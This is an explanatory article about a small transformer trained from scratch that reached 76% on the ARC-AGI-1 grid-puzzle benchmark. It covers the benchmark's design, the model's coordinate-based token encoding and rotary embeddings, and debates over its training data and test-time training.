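# The 75-million-parameter transformer that scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1

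## What was reported, and what the ARC-AGI-1 test asks

On 21 September 2026 Cognizant AI Lab, the research group of the IT services company Cognizant, reported that a small neural network had solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019 to test how well a machine picks up an unfamiliar rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the network's size as 75 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The network had no earlier training on text or images. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours in total on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor used for AI.

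In August 2026, TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reported scores of 97 to 98% on the same benchmark for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, general-purpose models from Anthropic and Google, so 76% alone would not have drawn much notice. Cognizant describes its result as matching language models with billions or even trillions of parameters, which is true of some large models but not the best ones. The result is unusual for how few resources it took. Cognizant also reports that a stripped-down version, which ran from start to finish in about 17 minutes, scored about 44%, and that a group of eight models reached about 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, a single model scored about 17%.

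Cognizant interprets the result to mean that scale is not the only source of capability, and that a model designed around a problem's structure can do a great deal with few resources. The company has a stake in that view. The 5 October issue of its newsletter, *AI Builder Brief* (2026), listed the model and also promoted its executives' case for networks of specialised agents over one all-powerful system. That stake has no bearing on whether the 76% score is correct.

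### One task, worked through

An ARC task consists of a few solved examples, called demonstration pairs, and at least one test input. Each demonstration pair shows an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver must produce the output grid for each test input. The table below shows a miniature task from the documentation of ARC Prize, the organisation that maintains the benchmark and runs its competitions. The numbers stand for colours, with 0 as the background, and a slash marks the start of a new row.

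| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Most people quickly see that the colour of the one coloured cell fills the whole grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Even here the solver has to go beyond the demonstration pairs. None of them contains colour 8, and in all three the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, whereas in the test input it is on the right. The rule "fill the grid with the colour found in the left column" would fit every demonstration but fail on the test input, where the left column has no coloured cell. The solver has to prefer the simpler, more general rule without being told to.

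Real tasks are bigger, with grids of any height and width from 1 to 30 cells and ten possible colours for each cell. A rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, slide one object until it touches another, extend a diagonal line that rebounds off an obstacle, or delete everything except the largest structure. Cognizant says tasks usually have two to six demonstration pairs; Chollet originally counted an average of 3.3. Each task has a different rule, so a solver never gets the thousands of near-identical examples that neural networks ordinarily learn from.

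The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid as well as the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a system that writes a grid cell by cell gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors. On a 9-by-10 grid, which matches the median height and width in Chollet's data, it would produce a perfect answer only about 40% of the time (0.99 to the power of 90). On a full 30-by-30 grid, it would do so about once in 8,500 attempts. In practice, errors are not independent, because a model that has found the rule tends to get all the cells right together.

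### What Chollet meant it to measure

The benchmark came out of an argument about what counts as evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that high skill at a fixed task is poor evidence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or enough knowledge written in by hand. A chess program built this way can be strong at chess and unable to do anything else. A person who plays chess well must have acquired the skill through some more general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, taking into account its priors (what it knows at the outset), its experience (how much practice it gets) and how far the new tasks lie from anything it has practised. Of two systems with the same priors and the same practice, the more intelligent is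 the one that ends up more skilled.

The design of ARC follows from this. Each task has only a few demonstration pairs, which limits experience. The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic assumptions that humans seem to be born with or acquire very early: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have symmetry, insides and outsides. A solver needs no language and no other facts about the world. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, because Chollet feared that a solver could crack machine-made tasks by working out the program behind them. The evaluation tasks were meant to be new to the developer as well as to the system, because otherwise the results might reflect the developer's intelligence instead of the system's. Chollet called this condition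 developer-aware generalisation.

People find the tasks manageable. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who attempted the original private evaluation tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. It also cites a New York University study that assigned ten online workers to each public evaluation task. For 99% of the tasks, at least one worker found the solution. This figure shows that the tasks are solvable, but it is not an average person's score and so isn't comparable to a machine's 76%.

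Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to approach ARC. He suggested writing software that searches for a small program to fit the demonstration pairs. A brute-force program search won the first public competition, in 2020, with about 20%, and no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, scored zero on the public evaluation set when given the tasks directly. By the end of 2024 the best private-set score had risen to 55.5%, largely through methods that adapt a neural network to each new task. The scores of 97 to 98% came less than two years later.

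Chollet had also listed possible weaknesses in the benchmark. With only 1,000 tasks, some would probably overlap in concept, and a system might find shortcuts that produce the right grids without the ability the test was meant to detect. He called his claims about what a solution would imply "highly speculative". His definition concerns skill-acquisition efficiency, which is hard to judge from Cognizant's 76% score without knowing how much knowledge of grids the engineers built into the model and how much practice it had on material resembling the test.

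### The four sets of tasks, and pass@2

Which tasks a system faced matters as much as how many it solved. In 2019 Chollet divided ARC into 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. The current division has four parts, as Chollet and colleagues set it out in their 2024 competition report:

| Set | Tasks | Published? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400, easier | Yes | Shows the format and the Core Knowledge that the tasks draw on |
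| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Yes | Lets researchers measure their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | No | Scores commercial models, which run on their owners' servers |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | No | Scores self-contained systems in competitions |

The last two sets are hidden. ARC Prize introduced the semi-private one in mid-2024. It is only semi-private because, to score a commercial model, ARC Prize must send the tasks to the company that runs it, which risks a leak. ARC Prize keeps both sets unpublished so that test-takers can't know the tasks in advance, and it recognizes official records only on these sets. Cognizant's 76% comes from the public evaluation set, whose tasks and answers anybody can download. ARC Prize has cautioned, on anecdotal evidence, that the sets may not be equally hard for people.

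The figure is also a pass@2 score. A solver may submit two output grids for each test input and gets credit if either is exactly right. *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on another neural network for such puzzles, calls this the official ARC-AGI metric. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and slips in entering an answer; the rule is now two. Some tasks have two or three test inputs, and under Chollet's original rule the solver must get all of them right to get credit for the task. On a set of 400 tasks, 76% means roughly 300 solved and 100 missed.

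The limit of two applies only to the grids the solver submits. It can first generate as many as its builders are willing to pay for, as long as it chooses the two without access to the answer. Chollet and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a score belongs to a method together with a compute budget, because a method that searches can always score higher with more computation. For that reason, Cognizant's four hours on one H100 are part of its result.

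### The terms for the model itself

Cognizant describes its system as a standard autoregressive transformer, trained from scratch. Each part of that phrase needs a little unpacking.

A transformer reads and writes sequences of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of one, but here it is a grid colour or a structural mark such as "new row", and the vocabulary has only 14 entries. At each position the network combines information from the other positions it has access to, and training determines how much weight each of them gets. In the miniature task above, a well-trained transformer would give heavy weight to the 8 in the test input and the uniform outputs in the demonstrations when writing the first cell of the answer.

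Parameters are the numbers that determine how the network does this combining. They start out random. During training, the network predicts a token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the correct token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. Millions of these corrections produce the finished model. A model with 75 million parameters is small by current standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* mentions as an example of a large model, has 405 billion, or 5,400 times as many.

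"Autoregressive" means that the model writes its output in order, with each token depending on those before it. If *c* stands for everything the model has been given (a demonstration pair and the test input) and the output grid is a sequence of tokens from y₁ to yₙ, the probability that the model assigns to the whole grid is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

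Cognizant's system uses the formula both to write grids and to score them. To write a grid, the model chooses a first token, then a second given the first, and so on to the end. To score an existing grid, it multiplies the probabilities it would have given each token, given the tokens before it. Grids that fit the rule the model has inferred score higher than grids that don't.

Training from scratch means that the model's parameters started at random values and it learned only from ARC-related data. The more common approach is to adapt a model already trained on a large body of text. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize competition, started from a language model with 8 billion parameters. Others had trained ARC models from scratch before Cognizant. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes several very small networks without pretraining, including the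 Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer known as mvakde reports training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers. Cognizant's contribution is a much higher score with the same general approach.

### A by-product of evolutionary search

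The model began as a supporting part of a different experiment. Cognizant AI Lab has long worked on evolutionary computation, a method modeled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a fitness function, discards the weak ones, makes altered copies of the strong ones and repeats. The lab's 2025 output included a book on neuroevolution, which uses such methods to develop neural networks, and a technique for adjusting large language models by evolution (Cognizant, 2026).

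Others had already applied the idea to ARC with success. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a system that evolves written instructions. A language model describes the rule in plain English, a second model applies that description to the demonstration inputs, and the fitness score reflects how many of the resulting outputs are correct. Fitness is easy to compute because the correct demonstration outputs are known.

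Cognizant's researchers searched for the output grid itself. They couldn't score a proposed test output against the correct one, because the correct one is what the search is meant to find. They therefore set out to train a fitness function, a model that would judge candidate grids and steer the search towards the right answer. This is difficult in ARC because a candidate's resemblance to the correct grid is a poor measure of how close it is to the right rule. A grid based on the wrong rule can match the correct grid in nearly every cell, and a grid based on the right rule but shifted over by one column can differ almost everywhere.

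The search did not work as well as the team had hoped. To test the fitness function, they had used a small transformer to propose grids for it to judge. The transformer turned out to be the more interesting half of the experiment, and the team redesigned it around the structure of ARC. The finished system still proposes several grids and then scores them, but the scores now come mostly from the transformer's own probabilities.

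### From puzzle to submission

The finished system handles a task in five stages.

1. Encoding turns the grids into one sequence of tokens. Every token also carries coordinates that give its row, its column and the grid it belongs to, so that the two-dimensional layout survives.
2. In training, the model learns to complete output grids, predicting four tokens ahead at each position. Its examples include recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of ARC grids. They also include the demonstration pairs of the public evaluation tasks, though not the test outputs that decide the score.
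3. To generate answers, the system makes several altered versions of the task, or views, in the same manner. The model writes an output grid for each view, and the system then reverses the alteration, so that all the candidate grids can be compared in the task's original colours and orientation.
4. Simple programmed checks filter the candidates. They remove any grid that breaks a relationship common to all the demonstration pairs. In the miniature task, where every output has the same size as its input, a 3-by-3 candidate would go out at this point.
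5. Ranking settles the choice among the rest. The model computes how probable it finds each surviving candidate in several views of the task, and the two with the strongest support become the submission.

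## How a grid puzzle becomes a sequence with coordinates

Cognizant's encoding has to turn a puzzle's grids into a sequence of tokens without losing their layout. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens. Ten stand for the ten colours, and the other four mark the start of the sequence, the end of the sequence, the boundary between two grids, and a new row.

The sequence begins with one demonstration pair, input first and then output. The test input follows, and the model then generates the test output one cell at a time. Each token has three coordinates: row, column and grid number.

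### A 2-by-2 example

The table below encodes the first demonstration pair and the test from the miniature fill-the-grid task above. The numbering is illustrative. It extends the scheme mvakde published for a similar model in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, and Cognizant's numbering may differ. Rows and columns are numbered from zero, and each separator has its own grid number.

| Part | Tokens, in order | Coordinates (row, column, grid) |
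|---|---|---|
| Opening mark | start | (0,0,0) |
| Demonstration input | 1, 0, new row, 0, 0, new row | (0,0,1) (0,1,1) (0,2,1) (1,0,1) (1,1,1) (1,2,1) |
| Boundary | separator | (0,0,2) |
| Demonstration output | 1, 1, new row, 1, 1, new row | (0,0,3) (0,1,3) (0,2,3) (1,0,3) (1,1,3) (1,2,3) |
| Boundary | separator | (0,0,4) |
| Test input | 0, 0, new row, 0, 8, new row | (0,0,5) (0,1,5) (0,2,5) (1,0,5) (1,1,5) (1,2,5) |
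| Boundary | separator | (0,0,6) |
| Test output | 8, 8, new row, 8, 8, new row | (0,0,7) (0,1,7) (0,2,7) (1,0,7) (1,1,7) (1,2,7) |
| Closing mark | end | (0,0,8) |

That makes 29 tokens. To answer, the model receives everything up to the third separator and writes the last seven tokens. The marks it writes determine the size of the answer. For example, a new-row mark after three 8s instead of two would make the output three cells wide. The coordinates follow from the tokens already written, so the model doesn't have to predict them. Each colour moves the position one column to the right, and each new-row mark moves it to the start of the next row.

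A single demonstration pair often fits more than one rule. From the pair in the table, a solver could conclude that the answer is always a grid full of 1s. The second and third pairs of the miniature task rule that out, but they are not in this sequence, so the model can benefit from them only if it has trained on them.

Leaving the other pairs out keeps the sequence short. The largest grid has 30 rows of 31 tokens (one for each cell's colour and one to mark a new row), or 930 tokens. Four such grids take 3,720 tokens, plus five for the start, the end and the separators. Four grids of the median size, 9 by 10, need only about 400. A task with six demonstration pairs and a test would have 14 grids, which at full size would take about 13,000 tokens. Since a transformer of this kind compares each token with all the earlier ones, a sequence 3.5 times as long needs about 12 times as many comparisons.

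### What a plain string loses

If the model received only each token's position in the sequence, horizontal neighbours would always be one place apart, but vertical neighbours would be W + 1 places apart in a grid W cells wide. That is 3 places in the example, 11 in a grid ten cells wide and 31 in the widest grids. The same distance would also mean different things in different puzzles. Moving eleven places on from a cell leads to the cell directly below it in a grid ten cells wide, but may lead to a cell further along the same row in a grid thirty cells wide.

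Comparing two grids is harder still. In the example, each output cell comes 7 places after the cell in the same position in the test input. Between two 30-by-30 grids, the gap is 931 places. When the grids differ in width, the gap also changes from row to row. From a 3-by-3 input to a 6-by-6 output, it is 13 places in the top row, 16 in the second and 19 in the third. In the table's coordinates, matching cells always have the same row and column, and their grid numbers differ by 2.

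The string still contains the whole layout. A program could recover every coordinate by counting tokens between new-row marks, and a transformer could in principle learn to do the same. But it would have to learn this from the data, in addition to the rules of the puzzles.

Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025), in *The role of positional encodings in the ARC benchmark*, showed how much the encoding of position can matter. They took an ARC task in which the solver must draw a line between the two ends of a row if both ends have the same colour. They trained one copy of CodeT5+, a language model for computer code, on 1,000 examples of the task, and another on examples rotated by 90 degrees, so that the lines ran vertically. A person would find the two versions equally hard, but the model did considerably better on the horizontal one. CodeT5+ favours tokens that are close together in the sequence.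 When the researchers changed it to favour the tokens that mattered in the vertical version, its results on that version improved significantly. This is not a general remedy, because they had to know which tokens mattered, but it identifies position as the cause.

Costa and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on individual ARC tasks. Row-and-column positions beat plain sequence positions at every model size, even when the plain string had brackets around each row. Row-and-column positions did best among the methods tested with 10,000 examples per task, but rotary embedding, which many language models use, was slightly ahead with 100,000. Each of these models learned one rule from thousands of examples, whereas an ARC solver must work out a new rule from a handful. The experiment therefore tests how well a network reads grids and provides little evidence about how well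 it infers rules.

Making all the grids the same size also keeps vertical distances constant. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a model that pads every grid with blank tokens before flattening it into a sequence. Padding did not fix all the failures, so the researchers also added border marks and two-dimensional positions. Padding also makes a small grid take as much computation to process as a large one, a problem that coordinates avoid.

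### How rotary embedding uses the coordinates

The network still needs a way to use the coordinates in its calculations. Cognizant says that each token receives them but does not name the encoding method. One option is to learn a list of numbers for each row, column and grid, and add it to the token's own list. Another is rotary position embedding, which mvakde uses in a three-coordinate form. Much of the evidence on how far coordinates help comes from models that use rotary embedding, but the resemblance between Cognizant's model and mvakde's does not show that Cognizant's uses it too.

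Rotary embedding acts on attention, the step that sets how much weight each token gives to the others. For every token, the network computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The higher this score, the more weight the first token gives to the second. Unless the network also encodes position, the score doesn't depend on where the two tokens are.

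Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary embedding to bring position into the score. The method treats two entries of a query or key as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If θ is the angle for one step, a token at position *m* has its arrow turned by *m*θ:

$$R_m=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix},\qquad (R_m q)^\top (R_n k)=q^\top R_{n-m}\,k$$

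The method is useful because the score in the second equation depends only on the difference between the two positions. The query *q* turns by an angle set by its position *m*, and the key *k* by an angle set by its position *n*. If each position adds 10 degrees, tokens at positions 3 and 4 turn by 30 and 40 degrees, and tokens at positions 23 and 24 turn by 230 and 240. In both cases the second arrow turns 10 degrees further than the first, so the same query and key produce the same score.

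Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Rethinking RoPE*, extend the method to any number of dimensions. For three coordinates, the simplest version splits the query and the key into three parts. The first part turns with the row *r*, the second with the column *c* and the third with the grid number *g*. If Δ stands for the difference between two tokens in one coordinate, then:

$$R_{(r,c,g)}=\begin{pmatrix}R_r&0&0\\0&R_c&0\\0&0&R_g\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{score}=q_1^\top R_{\Delta r}\,k_1+q_2^\top R_{\Delta c}\,k_2+q_3^\top R_{\Delta g}\,k_3$$

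In practice each part contains many arrows, which turn at different speeds. Liu and Zhou note that a rotation identifies a position uniquely only until the arrow comes full circle. An arrow that turns 10 degrees per step comes full circle after 36 steps, which is enough for the 31 columns of the largest grid.

The cell directly above another now always has a row number one lower and the same column and grid numbers, whatever the grid's width or position in the sequence. The same cell in the test input is likewise always a fixed difference away in grid number. A network that has learned to use either relation in one puzzle can apply it in any other.

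The simple version has a weakness with diagonals. Its score is a sum of separate terms for row, column and grid, and no term depends on row and column together. A single score can favour a particular diagonal neighbour, such as the cell one row down and one column across, but it can't favour every cell along a diagonal over all the cells beside it. A network with several layers can overcome this by combining scores. ARC has many diagonal lines, and the ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, had trouble with them in their earlier model. For their 2025 entry, they switched to a form of rotary embedding that also covers directions other than horizontal and vertical, according to their account published by Lambda (2025), the company that supplied their computing.

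### An earlier model with the same representation

In a Hacker News discussion, mvakde dated the first version of the model to December 2025, nine months before Cognizant's announcement. The vocabulary mvakde describes consists of the same 14 tokens as Cognizant's: ten colours and four marks for start, new row, grid boundary and end. The three coordinates also have the same meaning. These similarities do not establish that Cognizant's model was based on mvakde's, because anyone writing coloured grids as a sequence needs something like those 14 tokens, and ARC researchers were already discussing two-dimensional positions.

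The two models infer the rule in different ways. In mvakde's, a sequence contains only one input grid and its output, so the model has no demonstration pairs in its context when it produces an answer. Instead, it learns a list of numbers for each task, called a task embedding, and adds it to every token in all of that task's pairs, including recoloured and rotated copies. The embedding is meant to encode the rule the pairs share, while the grids supply the details that differ between pairs.

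The third coordinate lets the input and output grids be stacked like two sheets of paper, with their top left corners aligned. mvakde considered two coordinates inferior because the transformer would have to learn the grid's size indirectly. If both grids shared one flat surface, for instance side by side, the distance between matching cells would again depend on the first grid's width.

The first version had four layers and 28 million parameters and scored 27.5% on the public evaluation set. The second had eight layers and scored 44%. Both used the same coordinates, so the coordinates can't explain the improvement. mvakde attributes it mainly to the extra layers, a more modern transformer design and more varied training data. To find out what the 44% depended on, mvakde then changed one thing at a time:

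| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| One-dimensional instead of three-dimensional positions | 24% |
| No task embedding | 24% |
| Each task trained separately | 20% |
| Trained to predict input grids as well as outputs | About 40% |

Returning to one-dimensional positions lowered the score by 20 percentage points, nearly half. An unfinished draft of the post, mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, gives a score of 20% instead of 24% without the three-dimensional positions, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The draft also suggests that the weakened versions might catch up with longer training. The final post gives some reason to doubt this, since the version with one-dimensional positions and the one without a task embedding both levelled off at about 25%.

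The loss from removing the task embedding is easier to understand, because the model must then guess the task from the test input alone. It still solved 24%, which suggests that many ARC inputs are distinctive enough to identify their task. We can infer less from this result about Cognizant's model, because the demonstration pair in its sequence also helps to identify the rule.

A separate group found a similar benefit from two-dimensional positions. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats each puzzle as an image and trains an 18-million-parameter network on ARC data alone. The basic version scored 26.8% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Adding two-dimensional positions as fixed labels raised the score to 32.8%, and switching to two-dimensional rotary embedding raised it to 43.0%. Further changes, including placing the grids at varying positions and scales on a larger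 canvas, raised it to 54.5%. This network fills in all the cells of the answer together instead of writing them in order, so two-dimensional positions helped two different designs, by 16 points here and 20 in mvakde's test. It's reasonable to think that coordinates matter a good deal in Cognizant's model too, although neither experiment can show how much of the 76% depends on them.

### Geometry as prior knowledge

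The engineers give the model information about the puzzles, in the form of coordinates, that it would otherwise have to discover. This can be a serious objection under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes prior knowledge into account. He wrote that ARC should not be used to benchmark AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes.

The test assumes some geometry, though, because Core Knowledge includes a sense of distance and orientation, and Chollet argued that general AI systems should have it hard-coded. He pointed out that human solvers have a comparable advantage, since the brain has mechanisms that evolved specifically for navigating in two dimensions, and people become almost helpless in four.

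mvakde's own position is divided. The final post condemns designing assumptions into a model, while the draft defends three-dimensional positions as fair. One argument in mvakde's draft is that human solvers get the same information when they look at a puzzle, which is hard to dispute for rows and columns. The other is that the model learns its representations and nobody writes them in by hand. This is only partly true of the coordinates. The network learns what to do with them, but the developer chooses the coordinates and the rotation formula.

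Ordinary language models also have built-in assumptions about position. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) points out that most position embeddings are fixed by design and carry the assumption that words close together in a sentence matter more to each other than words far apart. A model that reads an ARC grid as text therefore starts with the wrong geometry for grids.

Coordinates can describe a chessboard or a spreadsheet as well as an ARC puzzle, and they don't specify what an object is, how to count or which rule applies. Two features of the three-coordinate rotary scheme give the model a little more help. Because attention scores depend on differences between coordinates, the network starts with a tendency to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Lining up the grids by their top left corners also makes it easy to copy a cell to the same place, which suits tasks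 whose output is the same size as the input. This alignment helps less when the output is a piece cut from the middle of the input, because matching cells then have different rows and columns.

The coordinates complicate any comparison with a large language model that receives the same puzzle as lines of digits. Some of the small model's efficiency may come from being given the layout rather than from better reasoning. In early 2025, when running OpenAI's o3 model on a single task cost thousands of dollars, Costa and colleagues suggested that a transformer with better information about position might reach similar scores with far fewer resources.

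## What the model was trained on, and how the examples were multiplied

Cognizant describes the training examples only briefly. They all related to ARC, and they included the demonstration pairs of the public evaluation tasks but not the test outputs used for scoring. The model had therefore practised on each evaluation task's own examples before answering it. At Chollet's average of 3.3 pairs per task, the 400 evaluation tasks would have supplied about 1,300 solved examples.

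### What "ARC-related data" can include

Cognizant names no data sets in its description, but the training data for similar systems is fairly standard. One such system is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that the Singapore lab Sapient presented in June 2025. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it was trained on 960 tasks: the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the 400 public evaluation tasks and 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a closely related collection. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, used a similar mix for ARC-AGI-2 and lists the pairs used. The model was trained on every pair from the training tasks and ConceptARC, including the test pairs, but only on the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks.

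Many systems add synthetic data. To make it, a programmer works out the rule of an existing task and writes a generator, a program that produces new pairs obeying that rule. For the miniature task that fills a grid with one colour, a generator would pick a grid size, a colour and a position at random, then produce the matching input and output, repeating this as often as needed. RE-ARC, a widely used collection, has generators for all 400 public training tasks, according to *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026). The system in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) is trained on RE-ARC, the training tasks, ConceptARC and the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs.

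Training on "ARC data" can therefore mean using very different numbers of examples. Hu and colleagues trained their image-based network, which reached 54.5%, on ARC data alone, without text or photographs. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, put its training examples at about 400,000 including RE-ARC, compared with 1,302 demonstration pairs in the original training tasks. When they trained the same network without RE-ARC, its best score was 40.0%. They also changed other settings, so the synthetic data may not explain the whole difference. Another ARC system, CHARM, gained 16 to 19 points from synthetic data.

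The only method Cognizant mentions for expanding its data is augmentation, the making of altered copies. This suggests that it used no synthetic pairs but doesn't establish it. The answer affects what the 76% means under Chollet's definition of intelligence. If the model learned from roughly 3,000 original pairs and altered copies of them, it acquired its skill from very little experience. If it also learned from several hundred thousand generated pairs, it had much more practice, and some of the credit would belong to the programmers who worked out the rules. A list of data sets would show whether synthetic pairs were used and let outsiders check whether any evaluation tasks appear in another collection with their answers. mvakde argues that synthetic data should be banned from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because a network can learn anything given enough of it.

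### Through the context or through the weights

A rule can reach Cognizant's model in two ways. The model can read it off the demonstration pair in its context, meaning the sequence in front of it. Or it can already have the rule in its weights, the parameters that training has adjusted, because it practised on that task's pairs. The difference matters when a single pair is ambiguous, as in this made-up task:

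| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Pair B | 4 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 |
| Pair C | 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 |
| Test | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Suppose the context contains only pair A. At least three rules explain it, and each gives a different answer to the test:

| Rule that explains pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Answer to the test |
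|---|---|---|---|
| The coloured cell falls to the bottom | Fits | Fits | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| The grid flips top to bottom | Fits | Fails | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 |
| The grid turns by 180 degrees | Fails | Fails | 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 |

Pair A alone fits three rules equally well, so a solver with two attempts would miss the right answer a third of the time. Pair B rules out the half turn and pair C rules out the flip, but neither pair is in the sequence.

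Because the output of pair C is public, the system can build a training sequence with pair A as the demonstration and pair C as the test. If the model initially gives the flip a higher probability, it predicts that the 6 will stay in the middle row. The correct output has the 6 at the bottom, so training makes that position more probable. A task with *n* pairs gives *n*(*n* − 1) sequences of this kind, so three pairs give six and six pairs give thirty. Cognizant presumably builds its training sequences this way, since they have the same form as the sequences the model must complete in the test.

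After enough of these corrections, the model tends to predict falling whenever it sees pair A or something like it. Pair A then works partly as a label that identifies the task, and the model applies what it learned from the other pairs, which is stored in its weights.

HRM receives an input grid and the task's identification number but no demonstration pair, so it must rely on its weights for the rule. ARC Prize calls this a major limitation, because HRM cannot attempt a task whose number it has not seen in training. Cognizant's model can attempt an unfamiliar task, because its sequence always contains one example of the rule, but it may not do well. The 150-million-parameter network in *BDH-CQ* (2026) learned from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, ConceptARC, three synthetic collections and some private examples. The public evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs are not on that list. The network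 scored 29.5% on those tasks with twice as many parameters as Cognizant's model. The comparison is loose, because its builders were aiming for the lowest possible cost per task, but it suggests that it is hard for a small network to infer a new rule from context alone.

Like mvakde's model, the Tiny Recursive Model learns an embedding for each task. When McGovern adapted a trained Tiny Recursive Model to new tasks by adjusting only the embeddings, it scored close to zero. Adjusting the whole network worked, so in that model, at least, learning a new task meant changing the weights that all tasks share. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, however, cite a variant of the image-based network that solves a significant fraction of tasks when only the task embedding changes.

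One could separate the two routes in Cognizant's model by training it without the demonstration pairs from half the evaluation tasks, then comparing its scores on the two halves.

### Whether this is training on the test

Test-time training means updating a model's weights on the examples that come with a test. OPIG's *Maybe we should train on our test set?* (2024), a blog post from a research group at Oxford, traces it to a 2020 paper by Yu Sun and colleagues. In their method, before a model classifies a picture, it trains on a question that can be generated from the picture without its label, such as how far the picture has been rotated. This adapts the model's weights to the kind of picture it has to classify. OPIG notes that using the correct label would be cheating. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without any skill, which is why machine-learning students are taught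 early never to train a model on its test set.

Such a method has more to learn from on ARC, because every task comes with solved examples. An MIT team led by Ekin Akyürek won second place in ARC Prize's 2024 paper competition for test-time training, which raised accuracy to six times that of the fine-tuned models it started from. Those models had learned general skills first and adapted to each task later. Cognizant's model apparently learns from everything in one run, starting from random weights. mvakde's model does the same, and when mvakde published it, critics argued that this was training on the test.

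Neither model was literally trained on the answers being scored, which are the test outputs. Every solver, including a human, receives the demonstration pairs, and nobody could infer the rule without them. ARC Prize took the same view of HRM, writing that its training involved no data leakage because the model never saw the evaluation tasks' test pairs. On the public set, anyone can download the test outputs too, so keeping them out of training depends on the developers' care.

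A stronger complaint is that these models learn all 400 evaluation tasks together, so practice on one task may help with another, while a person taking the test works on one puzzle at a time. mvakde accepts this criticism. When mvakde's model trained on each task separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. But that version also left out the 400 training tasks, so we can't tell from the drop how much the model gained from seeing the other evaluation tasks.

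Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used a fairer method. They trained a network on the ARC training tasks, then adapted a fresh copy of it to each evaluation task. The Tiny Recursive Model scored at most 37.5% this way, compared with the 44.6% its developer had reported when it learned all the tasks together. Other differences in training may explain part of that gap, but learning all the tasks together may well account for some of Cognizant's score.

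Official competitions provide the tasks together. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the current format for ARC-AGI-2, in which a single run covers all 240 hidden tasks and may last 12 hours on four L4s, a cheaper kind of Nvidia processor. In the 2025 competition, McGovern made use of this by submitting a network already trained on public tasks and training it for another 12,500 steps on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs. It scored 6.67% on the semi-private set. Training from scratch would have taken about 32 times the computation available. Cognizant's model is much quicker to train. McGovern estimates that an H100 does the work of about eight L4s, so the competition allows the equivalent of about six hours on one H100. A run of a little over four hours would fit, if the L4s' smaller memory were sufficient.

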